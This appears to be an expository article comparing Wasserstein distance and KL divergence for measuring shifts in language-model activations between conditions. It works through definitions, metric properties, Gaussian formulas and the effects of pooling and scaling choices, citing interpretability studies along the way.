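# Wasserstein Distance and KL Divergence for Comparing Neural Network Activations

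## Activation distributions and the two ways of measuring their difference

The Wasserstein distance and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence both measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. The Wasserstein distance belongs to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material as efficiently as possible, and the KL divergence belongs to information theory. Researchers use both to compare neural network activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer.

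A typical comparison involves two conditions, such as the same set of questions with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text). The researcher wants to know whether the activations differ between the conditions, and by how much. Researchers use the results to make claims about representational stability, the degree to which a model's internal representations stay the same when prompts or conditions change. Wasserstein distance and KL divergence can give quite different results for the same activations because their definitions differ.

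### Where an activation comes from

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on every token separately. Both add their output to the vector they received, and the running total is the residual stream. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes the residual stream at layer $k$ as a matrix $H_k$ with $d_{\text{model}}$ rows and one column per input token. Many studies call a single column, usually several thousand numbers long, "an activation". The residual stream is a natural place to measure because it is what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a shared communication channel, which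 attention heads and MLPs read from and write to.

Researchers also take readings from single MLP neurons and from sparse autoencoders. An MLP neuron gives one number per token, but that number is hard to interpret because one neuron's activity may bear on many seemingly unrelated features, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network packs more features into its vectors than the vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate them. It rewrites a residual-stream vector as a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. The definitions below apply to all of these readings, but the results depend on which one the researcher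 picks.

### From a set of prompts to a distribution

Changing almost any word of a prompt changes the activation vector, so one prompt is not enough to characterize a condition. Researchers therefore run many prompts under each condition and keep one activation from each, for example the one at the last token. Running $n$ prompts under the first condition gives $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in a $d$-dimensional space. These vectors are a sample from $P$, the distribution of activations over all prompts of that kind, which nobody observes in full. The empirical distribution puts weight $1/n$ on each sampled vector. The other condition gives vectors $y_1, \dots, y_m$, a sample from a distribution $Q$.

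Studies differ in what they treat as one point. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses the last-token activation of each instruction and compares conditions such as harmful and harmless requests. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) builds each cloud from the token activations in a short sliding window within a single answer. The Wasserstein distance between windows from opposing attempts at a problem helps locate where the reasoning diverges. *SOL* (2026) treats each text as an empirical distribution of its token activations, then compares whole collections of texts. Researchers reading about "the distance between two activation distributions" should therefore first check whether the points are prompts or tokens.

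Comparing only the average of each cloud is simpler, but it ignores differences in shape. Difference-in-means steering, a common way of controlling models, does roughly this. It adds the difference between two average activations to the model's residual stream to push its behaviour from one condition towards the other. Abdullaev and colleagues point out that such a uniform shift is the optimal way to turn one cloud into the other only if the clouds differ in position but not in shape. Real clouds may not meet this condition. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open language models, the team found that the last-token activations of harmful instructions fall into clusters with recognisable themes, which are lost in an average.

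### Questions of this kind

If a user rewords a question without changing its meaning, the activations should hardly change at any layer that represents meaning but not wording. Suppose instead that a developer adds a system prompt telling the model to be brief. The answers will change, and we can ask at which layers the activations also change, and whether they change for all questions or only some.

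Much interpretability research overwrites part of an activation mid-computation and observes how the output changes, on the assumption that the model could have produced the altered activation by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why this assumption can fail. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ in two dimensions, and a new activation combines the first coordinate of one natural point with the second coordinate of another. If the first point is at the right-hand edge of the disc and the second is at the top, the new point is at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also proves that the only convex shapes without such pairs are boxes aligned with the coordinate axes.

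Grant and colleagues then measured the shift in real models for three common interventions: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace of the activation between inputs. For the autoencoder, they compared 2,000 reconstructed vectors at layer 25 of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 natural ones. All three interventions gave a Wasserstein distance above the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. They note that such a shift does not by itself make an intervention invalid.

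*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for Google's Gemma 3, using simpler tools. After steering, patching and adding noise, the altered activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals (1 means the same direction), and their lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original length. The paper compares these figures with the natural variation between activations at the same position over 3,000 trials, where the middle 90% of pairs had cosines from 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. It concludes that the interventions stayed within the natural distribution. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion, because a cosine can be above 0.99 and still fall below the 0.997 that marks the bottom of the natural range. Comparing angles and lengths pair by pair also cannot show whether the distribution as a whole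 has kept its shape, which requires a measure defined on distributions.

### KL divergence

Take first the case of a finite list of possible outcomes. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under $P$, and $q_i$ its probability under $Q$. The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The logarithm is positive where $P$ gives an outcome more probability than $Q$, and negative where it gives less. The sum is the average of these log ratios, weighted by $P$, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. One can read the result as the average extra surprise of an observer who expects $Q$ when the outcomes come from $P$. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise.

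By convention, an outcome with $p_i = 0$ contributes nothing to the KL divergence. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) justifies this by the fact that $x\log x$ approaches zero as $x$ does. If $p_i > 0$ but $q_i = 0$ for any outcome, the divergence is infinite.

Activations vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over the activation space and probability densities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ replace the probabilities:

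$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

Here $x$ ranges over all possible activation vectors. As before, the divergence is infinite if $P$ puts any probability in a region where $Q$ puts none.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance comes from a problem about moving earth that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. In this problem, $P$ is a pile of earth and $Q$ is the pile we want to turn it into. The work of moving earth is its amount times the distance it travels, and the goal is to minimize the total work. Monge required all the earth at one spot to go to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich, who came to the problem through economic planning, allowed it to go to several, and the modern definition follows his version.

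A plan for the move is called a coupling. For distributions on finitely many points it is a table of numbers $\pi_{ij} \ge 0$, where $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that goes from point $x_i$ of $P$ to point $y_j$ of $Q$. Row $i$ must add up to $p_i$, the mass available at $x_i$, and column $j$ to $q_j$, the mass that $y_j$ should end up with. The same table is also a joint probability distribution whose two marginals are $P$ and $Q$. In general, with $\Pi(P,Q)$ for the set of all couplings, the two distances in common use are

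$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int \|x-y\|\,d\pi(x,y),$$

$$W_2(P,Q)=\left(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y)\right)^{1/2}.$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over all couplings $\pi$, and the integral is an average over $\pi$. For finitely many points, this average is the sum of $\pi_{ij}$ times the distance, or squared distance, from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The distance $\|x-y\|$ between two activations is called the ground cost. It is usually Euclidean, but the researcher may choose another distance. $W_1$ is the lowest average distance over all couplings. $W_2$ is the square root of the lowest average squared distance, so larger distances count more, and it is never smaller than $W_1$. Both have the same units as the activations.

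When two clouds have the same number of points, some optimal transport plan pairs each point of the first with exactly one point of the second, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) explains. $W_1$ is therefore the smallest average distance between paired points over all such pairings, and calculating it doesn't require a density.

"Earth mover's distance" normally means $W_1$. Grant and colleagues print its formula with unsquared distances, but they ran their software with the exponent set to 2. Anyone comparing values across papers has to check the exponent as well as the name.

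### An example on three bins

Suppose a researcher records how strongly one sparse-autoencoder feature activates and sorts the readings into three bins of equal width: weak, medium and strong. On the original prompts, half the readings are weak and half are medium, so $P = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. On paraphrases of those prompts, half are still weak, but a quarter are medium and a quarter are strong, so $Q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$.

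The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ has one term per bin:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.5}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.25}+0=0.5\log 2\approx 0.347 \text{ nats}.$$

The weak bin contributes nothing because the two probabilities agree, and the strong bin contributes nothing because $P$ has no mass there. In the other direction,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.5}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.5}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0}=\infty.$$

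The KL divergence of the paraphrase readings from the original readings is infinite because the paraphrases produced some strong readings and the original prompts produced none. It would still be infinite if only one in a thousand paraphrase readings were strong.

$W_1$ requires the transport plan that minimizes the total of mass times distance moved. Peyré shows that when the points lie on a line, a single sweep from left to right finds this plan. The sweep starts by sending as much mass as possible from the first source bin to the first target bin. It moves to the next source bin when the current one is empty, and to the next target bin when the current one is full. Here the sweep gives the following coupling.

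| From $P$ \ to $Q$ | Weak | Medium | Strong | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The optimal coupling moves only a quarter of the mass, by one bin from medium to strong, so $W_1 = 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$ bin widths. Other couplings satisfy the same totals but move the mass farther on average. For example, spreading the mass of every source bin over the target bins in proportion to $Q$ gives an average distance of 0.75 bin widths.

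On a line, $W_1$ can be checked by summing the absolute differences between the cumulative distributions. These are $(0.5, 1, 1)$ for $P$ and $(0.5, 0.75, 1)$ for $Q$, which gives $0 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.25$ bin widths. $W_2$ uses the same transport plan and equals $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1^2} = 0.5$ bin widths. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes neither distance, since the plan can be reversed. The KL divergence of 0.347 nats and the $W_1$ distance of 0.25 bin widths have no common scale, so the two values can't be compared to decide which difference is larger.

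### Output probabilities are a different matter

In papers on language models, "KL divergence" often refers to the model's output, not its activations. Interpretability researchers use it, for instance, to measure how much a prompt changes what the model is likely to write next. This is much easier to calculate because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary after its last layer. Running the model under two conditions produces two complete lists of probabilities, and the discrete formula then gives the exact KL divergence for the next token.

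KL divergence is harder to compute over whole strings of text because there are infinitely many of them. The standard approach is to estimate it by sampling strings from the first model and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the two models. Amini and colleagues note that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative, although the true value never is. They reduce the noise by computing the exact next-token divergence at each position along the sampled strings. Even the simpler estimate has the major advantage that both models give the exact probability of every sampled string.

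A network computes the activation vector $x$ but not its density $p(x)$, so a researcher must infer the log ratio of the densities from the two clouds of activations. Two clouds of continuous vectors practically never share a point, so every point in the first has probability zero under the second. Putting the empirical distributions directly into the KL formula therefore gives an infinite divergence, however similar the conditions are. Estimating the KL divergence between activations requires further assumptions or a further model.

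The two calculations also measure different things. Grant and colleagues describe the behavioral null-space, the set of changes to an activation that leave the output of all later layers unchanged. Suppose an intervention adds such a vector $v$ to every activation in a cloud. The output probabilities stay the same, so the output KL is zero, but the Wasserstein distance between the old and new clouds is $\|v\|$, which may be large. Such a shift doesn't undermine claims about the computation as a whole, but it can mislead a researcher making a claim about one of the layers in between.

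## What each measure responds to

A study of representational stability often covers many conditions. For example, a researcher with thirty system prompts may want to know which ones produce similar activations and whether the prompts fall into groups. The values for all the pairs must then be consistent with one another, like the distances between towns on a map. A metric is a measure that guarantees this consistency.

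### The metric axioms

A metric $D$ gives every pair of distributions a non-negative number, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is symmetric, so $D(P,Q)=D(Q,P)$. It also obeys the triangle inequality,

$$D(P,R)\le D(P,Q)+D(Q,R),$$

which means that going from $P$ to $R$ by way of $Q$ is never shorter than going directly.

KL divergence meets the first condition but neither of the others. The three-bin example was extremely asymmetric, with a divergence of 0.347 nats in one direction and infinity in the other. The asymmetry is milder when the distributions overlap everywhere. For two Gaussians (bell curves) with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the KL divergence of the narrow one from the wide one is 0.32 nats, and that of the wide one from the narrow one is 0.81 nats. The second value is larger because the wide distribution often produces values that are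 very improbable under the narrow one.

KL divergence can violate the triangle inequality. Between two Gaussians with variance 1, it is half the squared difference between the means. For three such Gaussians with means 0, 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.5 nats from the first to the second, 0.5 from the second to the third, and 2 from the first to the third, which is twice the sum of the two steps. The Wasserstein distances are 1, 1 and 2, which satisfy the inequality.

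The square root of the KL divergence satisfies the triangle inequality for Gaussians that share a covariance, where it turns the three values into 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, but not in general. In *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived the largest direct divergence possible between Gaussians, given the divergences of the two steps. If the steps have small divergences $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, the direct divergence can reach about $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+2\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_2} = (\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2})^2$, so the square root almost satisfies the triangle inequality when the distributions are close. For two steps of 0.5 nats, their exact formula gives a maximum of 3.30 nats, whose square root is 1.82, more than the 1.41 that the triangle inequality allows. Three Gaussians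 with the same mean and variances of 3.15, 1 and 0.32 reach this maximum, which is the same in any number of dimensions.

Wasserstein distances satisfy all the metric axioms. Peyré proves the triangle inequality by joining two transport plans. Suppose one optimal plan turns $P$ into $Q$ and another turns $Q$ into $R$. Following both moves each bit of mass from some point $x$ through $y$ to $z$, and ignoring the stop at $y$ leaves a valid plan from $P$ to $R$. The straight line from $x$ to $z$ is no longer than the route through $y$, so for $W_1$ the average distance moved under the joined plan is at most the sum of the averages for the two separate plans. The optimal plan from $P$ to $R$ can only match or lower that average. A similar argument works for $W_2$, but not for its square, which is 1, 1 and 4 in the example above, where 4 is more than 1 + 1. Squared distances therefore need a square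 root before they can serve as a metric.

The triangle inequality matters for clustering because it limits how different the members of a group can be. If every condition in a group lies within $r$ of a central one, no two are more than $2r$ apart. KL divergence gives no such limit. In the Gaussian example, both outer distributions are 0.5 nats from the middle one and 2 nats from each other. The inequality also matters for multidimensional scaling, which researchers often use to plot conditions as points on a plane, with distances as close as possible to the measured ones. No triangle has sides of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so any such plot of these three distributions will distort the KL values.

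Wasserstein distance isn't the only option for researchers who need a metric. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is built from KL divergence, is symmetric. It is always finite because the mixture $M = (P+Q)/2$ has mass wherever $P$ or $Q$ does. Its values range from 0 to $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, and its square root is a metric. A researcher who only needs a metric could therefore use that square root, so choosing Wasserstein distance requires a further reason.

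### Distributions that do not overlap

The KL formula contains no term for the distance between outcomes. Suppose a feature's readings fall into the weak, medium and strong bins with probabilities $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. One rewording of the prompts changes these to $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ and another to $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$. The KL divergence of the original readings from the new ones is 1.46 nats in both cases. $W_1$ is 0.7 bin widths for the first rewording and 1.4 for the second, because the same amount of mass moves twice as far.

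This difference is largest when the distributions don't overlap at all. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give an example with two parallel lines. Let $P$ be uniform on a vertical segment of length 1, and let $Q$ be the same segment moved sideways by $\theta$. All the mass has to move by $|\theta|$, so $W_1=|\theta|$. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions for any $\theta$ other than zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ whether $\theta$ is 0.001 or 1,000, because the average distribution $M$ has exactly half the density of $P$ on one segment and half that of $Q$ on the other. (The paper's printed definition of Jensen-Shannon divergence lacks the two factors of one half, but its value of $\log 2$ requires them.)

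Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a better objective for training image generators, which need a measure that falls steadily as the generated images approach real ones. The same problem can arise when researchers compare activations. Suppose natural activations do not vary in some direction, and a researcher steers the model by adding a vector in that direction. KL divergence would be infinite and Jensen-Shannon divergence would be $\log 2$ at any steering strength, so neither could distinguish weak steering from strong steering.

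A common remedy is to add noise until the distributions overlap. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both segments, the KL divergence becomes $\theta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is finite and grows with the gap. But it also depends on $\sigma$, which the researcher chooses, and halving $\sigma$ quadruples the divergence. The noise doesn't change $W_1$, which is still $|\theta|$.

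Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a general ordering for distributions on a bounded space. If a sequence of distributions approaches a target in KL divergence, it also approaches it in Jensen-Shannon divergence, and if it does so in Jensen-Shannon divergence, it does so in $W_1$. Approaching the target in $W_1$ guarantees neither of the others. As the gap between the parallel lines shrinks to zero, so does $W_1$, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ and the KL divergence stays infinite. Two inequalities in Peyré's book combine to show how closely a small KL divergence limits $W_1$. If no two activations are more than $L$ apart, then

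$$W_1(P,Q)\le L\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The bound is of little use when $L$ is very large. If a new condition moves one activation in a thousand by 1,000 units, always in the same direction, and leaves the rest unchanged, the KL divergence of the original distribution from the new one is at most about 0.001 nats, though it can be enormous in the other direction. $W_1$ is 1 unit, the same as if every activation had moved 1 unit in that direction. A researcher who finds a large Wasserstein distance should therefore check whether a few extreme activations account for it.

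Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, compared networks that respond differently each time they receive the same input, as brains do and as some artificial networks do by design. Each input therefore produces a distribution of activations. They chose between measures by looking at how each one behaves when two such distributions don't overlap. If the noise shrinks to nothing, each distribution becomes a single point, and they wanted the measure to become related to the ordinary distance between the points, $\|x-y\|$. KL divergence instead goes to infinity. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, goes to a constant, however far apart the points are.

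The team chose two measures that pass this test. One was Wasserstein distance, which becomes exactly $\|x-y\|$. The other was the energy distance,

$$\mathcal{E}(P,Q)=\Big(\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. It subtracts the average distances within each distribution from the average distance between them, and for single points it becomes $\sqrt{\|x-y\|}$. The energy distance belongs to the family of maximum mean discrepancies (MMD), which compare distributions through average similarities between samples. It requires no transport plan and, as the team notes, its estimates converge much faster in high dimensions. The point-mass argument is a good reason to reject KL divergence for networks with little or no noise, but it doesn't favour Wasserstein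 distance over the energy distance.

### Two Gaussians

Both measures have exact formulas for Gaussians, and these show what each responds to when the distributions do overlap. Let $P$ and $Q$ be Gaussians in $d$ dimensions with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$. A covariance matrix records how much the activations vary in each direction. The KL divergence is

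$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\Big[(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^\top\Sigma_Q^{-1}(\mu_P-\mu_Q)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_Q^{-1}\Sigma_P)-d+\log\frac{\det\Sigma_Q}{\det\Sigma_P}\Big],$$

and the Wasserstein distance is

$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

KL divergence is a relative measure because the inverse covariance $\Sigma_Q^{-1}$ divides each squared shift of the mean by the variance of $Q$ in that direction. The Wasserstein formula has no such division, so a shift of one unit counts the same in every direction. Its second term, the squared Bures distance, compares the covariances. When the two distributions vary along the same axes, this term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along each axis.

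As an example, let $Q$ be a two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Each row of the table describes one change to $Q$ and compares the resulting distribution, $P$, with $Q$.

| Change | $W_2$ | KL of $P$ from $Q$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 1 in the wide direction | 1 | 0.005 |
| Mean moves by 1 in the narrow direction | 1 | 50 |
| Standard deviation doubles in the wide direction | 10 | 0.81 |
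| Standard deviation doubles in the narrow direction | 0.1 | 0.81 |

A shift of 1 is small in a direction where activations already vary by 10, but large in one where they vary by 0.1. KL divergence is much higher for the second shift, while $W_2$ is the same for both. Doubling the spread in each direction gives equal KL values, but $W_2$ values that differ by a factor of 100. The two measures can also rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders, as the second and third rows show.

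The formulas also differ when an intervention removes all variation in one direction. The KL divergence of the original Gaussian from the flattened one is then infinite, while $W_2$ stays finite and equals the standard deviation that the intervention removed.

$W_2$ splits into a part for the means and a part for everything else, even when the distributions are not Gaussian. Peyré proves that

$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+W_2(P_0,Q_0)^2,$$

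where $P_0$ and $Q_0$ are the same distributions moved so that their means are zero. A researcher can therefore report how much of the squared distance comes from a shift of the whole cloud, which difference-in-means steering could reproduce, and how much from a change of shape. For non-Gaussian distributions, the Bures term captures only the part of the shape that the covariances describe. It never exceeds the true shape term, so putting the means and covariances of any two distributions into the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound on their $W_2$.

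Duong and colleagues made this split adjustable. They multiplied the mean term by a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 and the Bures term by $2-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary Gaussian $W_2$. The distance depends only on the means when $\alpha=2$ and only on the covariances when $\alpha=0$. To compare two networks, they averaged the squared distance over all inputs and took the square root. They also rotated one network's activation space to minimize the result, because neurons in separate networks have no shared order. This step isn't needed when comparing two conditions within one model.

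They tested the method on 99 artificial networks, each responding to five inputs with two-dimensional Gaussians. The five means lay on a line and were the same in every network. Only the noise differed, forming a grid of 11 correlation levels by 9 scale levels. They rotated each network at random, computed the distances between all pairs, and used multidimensional scaling to plot the networks on a plane. The plot recovered the grid with $\alpha=1$. It did not with $\alpha=2$, because the networks had identical means. It also failed with $\alpha=0$, because a quarter turn makes positively correlated noise look negatively correlated, and only the line of means shows how a network has been rotated.

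Two other standard methods for comparing networks, representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment, also failed, while the energy distance succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that comparing average responses can miss real structure, though the team built the networks to produce this result. The team had already ruled out KL divergence with the point-mass argument and did not include it, so the experiment is not evidence against it.

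Duong and colleagues also applied the split to recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice, approximating the responses as Gaussian. When the mice saw simple striped patterns, the animals differed more in the covariance of their responses than in the means. When they saw natural scenes, they differed more in the means. Duong and colleagues then compared 1,800 variational autoencoders (networks that encode each image as a Gaussian) and used each network's nearest neighbours to predict how it had been trained. Many of these predictions were more accurate when the distance included the covariances.

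The metric axioms hold for the true distances, but not necessarily for estimates of them. Duong and colleagues found that their estimated energy distances sometimes violated the triangle inequality slightly, so they corrected this before analysing the results.

### What a small value guarantees

Researchers usually compare activations to find out whether something that depends on them will change, such as the score of a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates used to detect some property of the text. A readout is any function $f$ that turns an activation into a single number. Both measures limit how much a readout's average can differ between two conditions, but the limits apply to different readouts.

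For $W_1$, the relevant readouts are those with a limited slope. A readout has slope at most 1 if moving the activation by some distance never changes the output by more than that distance. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, present as a simple alternative formula for $W_1$, is

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{f\text{ with slope}\le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(y)]\Big).$$

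One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Any transport plan pairs points $x$ of $P$ with points $y$ of $Q$, and $f(x)-f(y)$ is at most $\|x-y\|$ for every pair. The difference between the averages of $f$ therefore can't exceed the average distance moved under any plan, including the best one, whose average distance is $W_1$. The harder half is that some readout reaches this limit, so $W_1$ is the smallest bound that holds for every such readout.

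If a readout's slope is at most $K$, its average output can differ between the conditions by at most $K$ times $W_1$. The slope of a linear probe is the length of its weight vector, so if that length is 2 and $W_1$ is 0.25, the probe's average score can differ by at most 0.5. The same bound holds with $W_2$, which is never smaller than $W_1$. The bound is weak for steep readouts, which may include the rest of the network, and it doesn't apply to thresholds. With the two parallel lines, a threshold at the midpoint outputs 0 for every activation on the left line and 1 for every activation on the right line, however small $W_1$ is.

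KL divergence does cover thresholds. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the probabilities of any event $A$:

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The same limit applies to the change in the average of any readout with values between 0 and 1, however steep or irregular the readout is. For a readout with a wider range, we multiply the limit by the width of the range. In the earlier three-bin example, the KL divergence of 0.347 nats limits the change in any event's probability to 0.42, and the largest actual change is 0.25. Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 1 or more, which adds no information because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, stays below 1 for any finite divergence.

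Pinsker's inequality gives no limit for unbounded readouts, such as the raw score of a linear probe. In the example where one activation in a thousand moved by 1,000 units, the average score of a probe aligned with that move changes by 1, even though the KL divergence in one direction is only about 0.001 nats.

KL divergence also determines how quickly a statistical test can tell two conditions apart. Suppose we draw $n$ independent activations from one condition and have to decide whether it was $P$ or $Q$, knowing both distributions exactly. We first fix the probability of rejecting $P$ when $P$ is true, for example at 5%. Stein's lemma, a standard result in information theory, then gives the rate at which the other error becomes rarer. The best test's probability of accepting $P$ when $Q$ is true shrinks roughly as

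$$e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

If the divergence is 0.5 nats, each additional activation eventually divides this probability by about 1.6. If it is 2 nats, the factor is about 7.4. Wasserstein distance has no comparable relation to testing, because activations from two conditions can lie very close together and still be perfectly distinguishable.

The asymmetry of KL divergence makes sense here because the two kinds of error can become rarer at different rates. In the three-bin example, where the divergence was infinite in one direction, a single strong reading is enough to prove that the sample came from the paraphrases, but no single reading can prove that it came from the original prompts.

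### Invertible transformations

Applying the same invertible transformation to the activations of both conditions does not change the KL divergence. Where the transformation stretches or squeezes a region, it multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. Most such transformations do change the Wasserstein distance. For example, multiplying every coordinate by 10 makes it ten times as large. Shifting or rotating both sets of activations together leaves it unchanged.

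Transformations that lose information can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. Peyré notes that this holds for all measures based on density ratios, including Jensen-Shannon divergence. A transformer block computes its output from the activations of all the tokens at the layer below, so if a researcher treats the activations of a whole prompt as one long vector, the true KL divergence between two conditions can't increase from one layer to the next. An estimate that rises must contain some error. The KL divergence for the last token alone can increase, because attention can bring in information about the condition from earlier tokens. Wasserstein distance can rise or fall between layers in either case.

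The invariance of KL divergence is an advantage for some questions, such as whether the activations carry any information about the presence of a system prompt or another condition. The answer shouldn't depend on the units of the activations or on how the network encodes the information. If the activations at one layer are ten times as long as at another but otherwise the same, KL divergence is the same at both layers, while Wasserstein distance differs unless the researcher first rescales the activations, for example by whitening them (giving them unit variance in every direction).

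KL divergence's invariance to invertible transformations is a defect when a researcher wants to know whether a particular probe or steering vector will still work. These tools have fixed weights, so they depend on where the activations lie. An invertible transformation can bend two well-separated clouds into interlocking spirals that no linear probe could separate cleanly, yet the KL divergence between them stays the same. If the arms of the spirals lay close together, $W_1$ would be small, and the duality above would correctly imply that a probe of moderate slope could detect little difference between them.

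An estimate of KL divergence may keep only part of the true divergence's invariance. If researchers fit a Gaussian to each cloud of activations and apply the closed-form formula, they get the same result after any invertible linear transformation of both clouds. An invertible nonlinear transformation can change the estimate, even though the true divergence stays the same, because the changes in the fitted means and covariances need not cancel.

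## Choosing and scaling the activations

Before comparing activations, a researcher has to decide which layer and tokens to read, whether to average over tokens, and how to scale the vectors. Each decision can discard information. Rescaling both sets of vectors by the same factor also changes the Wasserstein distance, though not the true KL divergence.

### Layers and tokens

A comparison at one layer misses any difference that appears only at other layers. But Wasserstein distances from different layers are not directly comparable, because they depend on the scale of the activations, which can vary from layer to layer. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest values at every layer of 27 open models in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. In Qwen2.5 the peak jumps at an early or middle layer and then stays high, while in Gemma it climbs more gradually.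 Dividing each Wasserstein distance by the typical distance between two baseline activations at the same layer removes the effect of scale.

Many studies keep only the activation of each prompt's last token. Attention gives that token access to everything before it, but its activation mainly serves to predict what comes next. The usual alternative is mean pooling, which averages the activations of all the tokens. This keeps information that many tokens share, but it dilutes information that only a few carry and discards token order. Max pooling takes the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens, which preserves brief, strong signals but is sensitive to outliers. The best choice varies by task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the three methods for detecting environmental, social and governance content in sentences. The last token worked best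 for the environmental task, and max pooling worked best for the other two.

For the same model and texts, the choice of pooling can determine whether activations look stable under paraphrase. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) wrote seven paraphrases of a document describing an AI agent's identity and compared them with documents describing seven other agents. With mean pooling at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine distance was 0.0106 among versions of the same document and 0.0260 between these and the other documents. With the last token, the averages were 0.234 and 0.238, and the difference was not significant. The experiment is small and uses a single original document.

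*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also found that averaging activations helped locate the faulty step in an AI agent's failed attempt. With Qwen3.5-9B, the basic method found the right step 39% of the time using averages and 29% using last-token activations. On another benchmark, the two tied at 21%.

A researcher can instead keep each token's activation as a separate point. This preserves the variation within each prompt but gives longer prompts more weight. Tokens from the same prompt are also not independent, which complicates significance tests.

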